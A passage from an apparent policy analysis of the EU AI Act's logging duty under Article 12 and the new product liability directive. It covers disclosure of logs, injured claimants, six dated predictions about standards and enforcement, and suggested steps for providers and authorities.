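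The question is harder if the log never existed, because the manufacturer only has to disclose evidence it has. The passenger would have to argue that the lack of a log itself broke a mandatory safety requirement. Her argument is better than the objection the manufacturer could make, that a log records accidents and does not prevent them, because one purpose of the log under Article 12 is to identify situations in which the system may endanger health or safety. If the log shows that the doors often nearly hit someone, engineers can correct the fault before anyone gets hurt.

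A claimant could also rely on the difficulty of proof. According to the directive's recitals, she does not have to describe an AI system's specific characteristics or how they make the case harder to prove (European Union, 2024). A manufacturer without a log would struggle to answer expert evidence that the system had probably failed.

An injured person normally has three years to sue from the time she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The AI Act only requires firms to keep logs for six months, so the firm may lawfully have deleted the evidence by the time she finds a lawyer. A firm that learns of an injury would be wise to keep the log anyway.

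The directive is much less useful to the rejected job applicant. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but discrimination or a lost job is not enough. Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the directive matters more than the AI Act to small firms that build software. This is not true of the ranking software, though it may be true of an app that deletes customers' photos.

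The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. The MEP Brando Benifei discusses the resulting gaps with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Lawmakers are divided on whether to bring back AI liability rules, as *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October. For now, the applicant has to rely on equality law, data protection law and whatever the employer's log contains.

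The liability directive will start unevenly across countries because each must write it into national law. The German government (Bundesregierung) presented its bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), in February. According to Januschewsky, the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, five days before the deadline.

Where the new rules are in force, they will cover some systems that the AI Act's logging duty does not. A system first sold in March 2027 may be exempt from Article 12, but its maker can still face a disclosure order and a presumption of defect. The maker therefore has a reason to keep logs even without a duty to keep them.

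### Six predictions

The predictions in the table are inferences from the precedents. The percentages are judgements, not the result of a calculation.

| Prediction | Precedent | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the Commission cites the European logging standard by 2 August 2028, it attaches at least one restriction | The radio equipment standards, cited with restrictions in 2025 | 65% | A citation without restrictions |
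| The Commission adopts no common specification on logging by 2 December 2027 | The 15 months from agreed draft to adoption for products such as contact lenses | 95% | Adoption by that date |
| The logging duty for Annex III systems takes effect on 2 December 2027 without another postponement | The Commission's refusal to delay the machinery requirements; the medical extensions point the other way | 80% | A later date in the Official Journal |
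| No cited standard covers human oversight on 2 December 2027 | The year between the enquiry and publication of the quality management standard | 80% | A citation covering Article 14 by that date |
| No authority announces a fine solely for a breach of Article 12 or 14 before 2 December 2028 | Advice first for radio equipment, leniency for medical certificates | 85% | Such a fine |
| The first published enforcement decision on logging, if one appears by the end of 2029, concerns absent or withheld logs, not a poor choice of events | German checks in 2025, which found formal faults such as missing CE markings | 75% | A first decision that turns on which events the provider chose |

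The prediction that the duties will not be postponed again, put at 80%, is the least certain. The three medical extensions were caused by a shortage of certificates, which would not affect most AI providers. But if the logging standard is still unpublished in the summer of 2027, industry will have a strong argument for more time, and 80% would then be too high.

The Commission seems likely to place restrictions on the logging standard because the draft leaves providers so much choice, as the radio equipment standards did. But JTC 21 could remove these choices after the public enquiry, and the Commission's observers on the committee may get their objections resolved before publication.

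The prediction about absent logs could be wrong if the first case starts with a complaint. An inspector on a routine visit will probably ask whether a log exists, but a rejected applicant with a lawyer will ask why it omits her ranking, which directly raises the question of how the logged events were chosen.

If the six predictions were independent, the chance that all of them are right would be about one in four, so at least one will probably be wrong.

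### What providers and authorities could do now

The provider of the ranking software does not have to wait for a cited standard before it starts logging. It could use the draft's categories and record at least every ranking, software version and overruled result. Since nobody can recover unrecorded events, it would do better to record too many at first than too few, as far as privacy law allows.

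The provider and its customers could also agree on three practical points in their contracts:

- The provider's log and the employer's personnel system use the same reference number for each application.
- Neither side deletes a log after a complaint, an accident or a letter from a lawyer.
- The software shows the employer clearly when someone has switched logging off.

By 2 August 2027, each country should have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, a programme in which firms can develop and test AI systems under an authority's supervision. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the logging duty starts four months later. A small provider could use those months to find out whether the authority considers the list of events it plans to log sufficient. The authority's answer would not bind a court, but it would be more useful than the provider's own guess.

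Authorities could publish a short list of records they expect in every log, without waiting for the Commission's guidelines. They would have to present it as their reading of Article 12, because they cannot add requirements to the law. Timestamps and software versions would be uncontroversial. Overruled rankings would provoke more argument, but it would be better to have it before December 2027 than after two years of missing records.

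They could also collect the evidence that the earlier regimes lack. If one authority in each of the 27 countries judged the same ten sample logs, the 270 results would show how far inspectors disagree. Inspecting some providers at random, as well as following up complaints, would give a first estimate of how many keep adequate logs. Even 100 random inspections across the EU would be useful. If 30 of those logs were inadequate, the true share of inadequate logs would probably be between about 20% and 40%.
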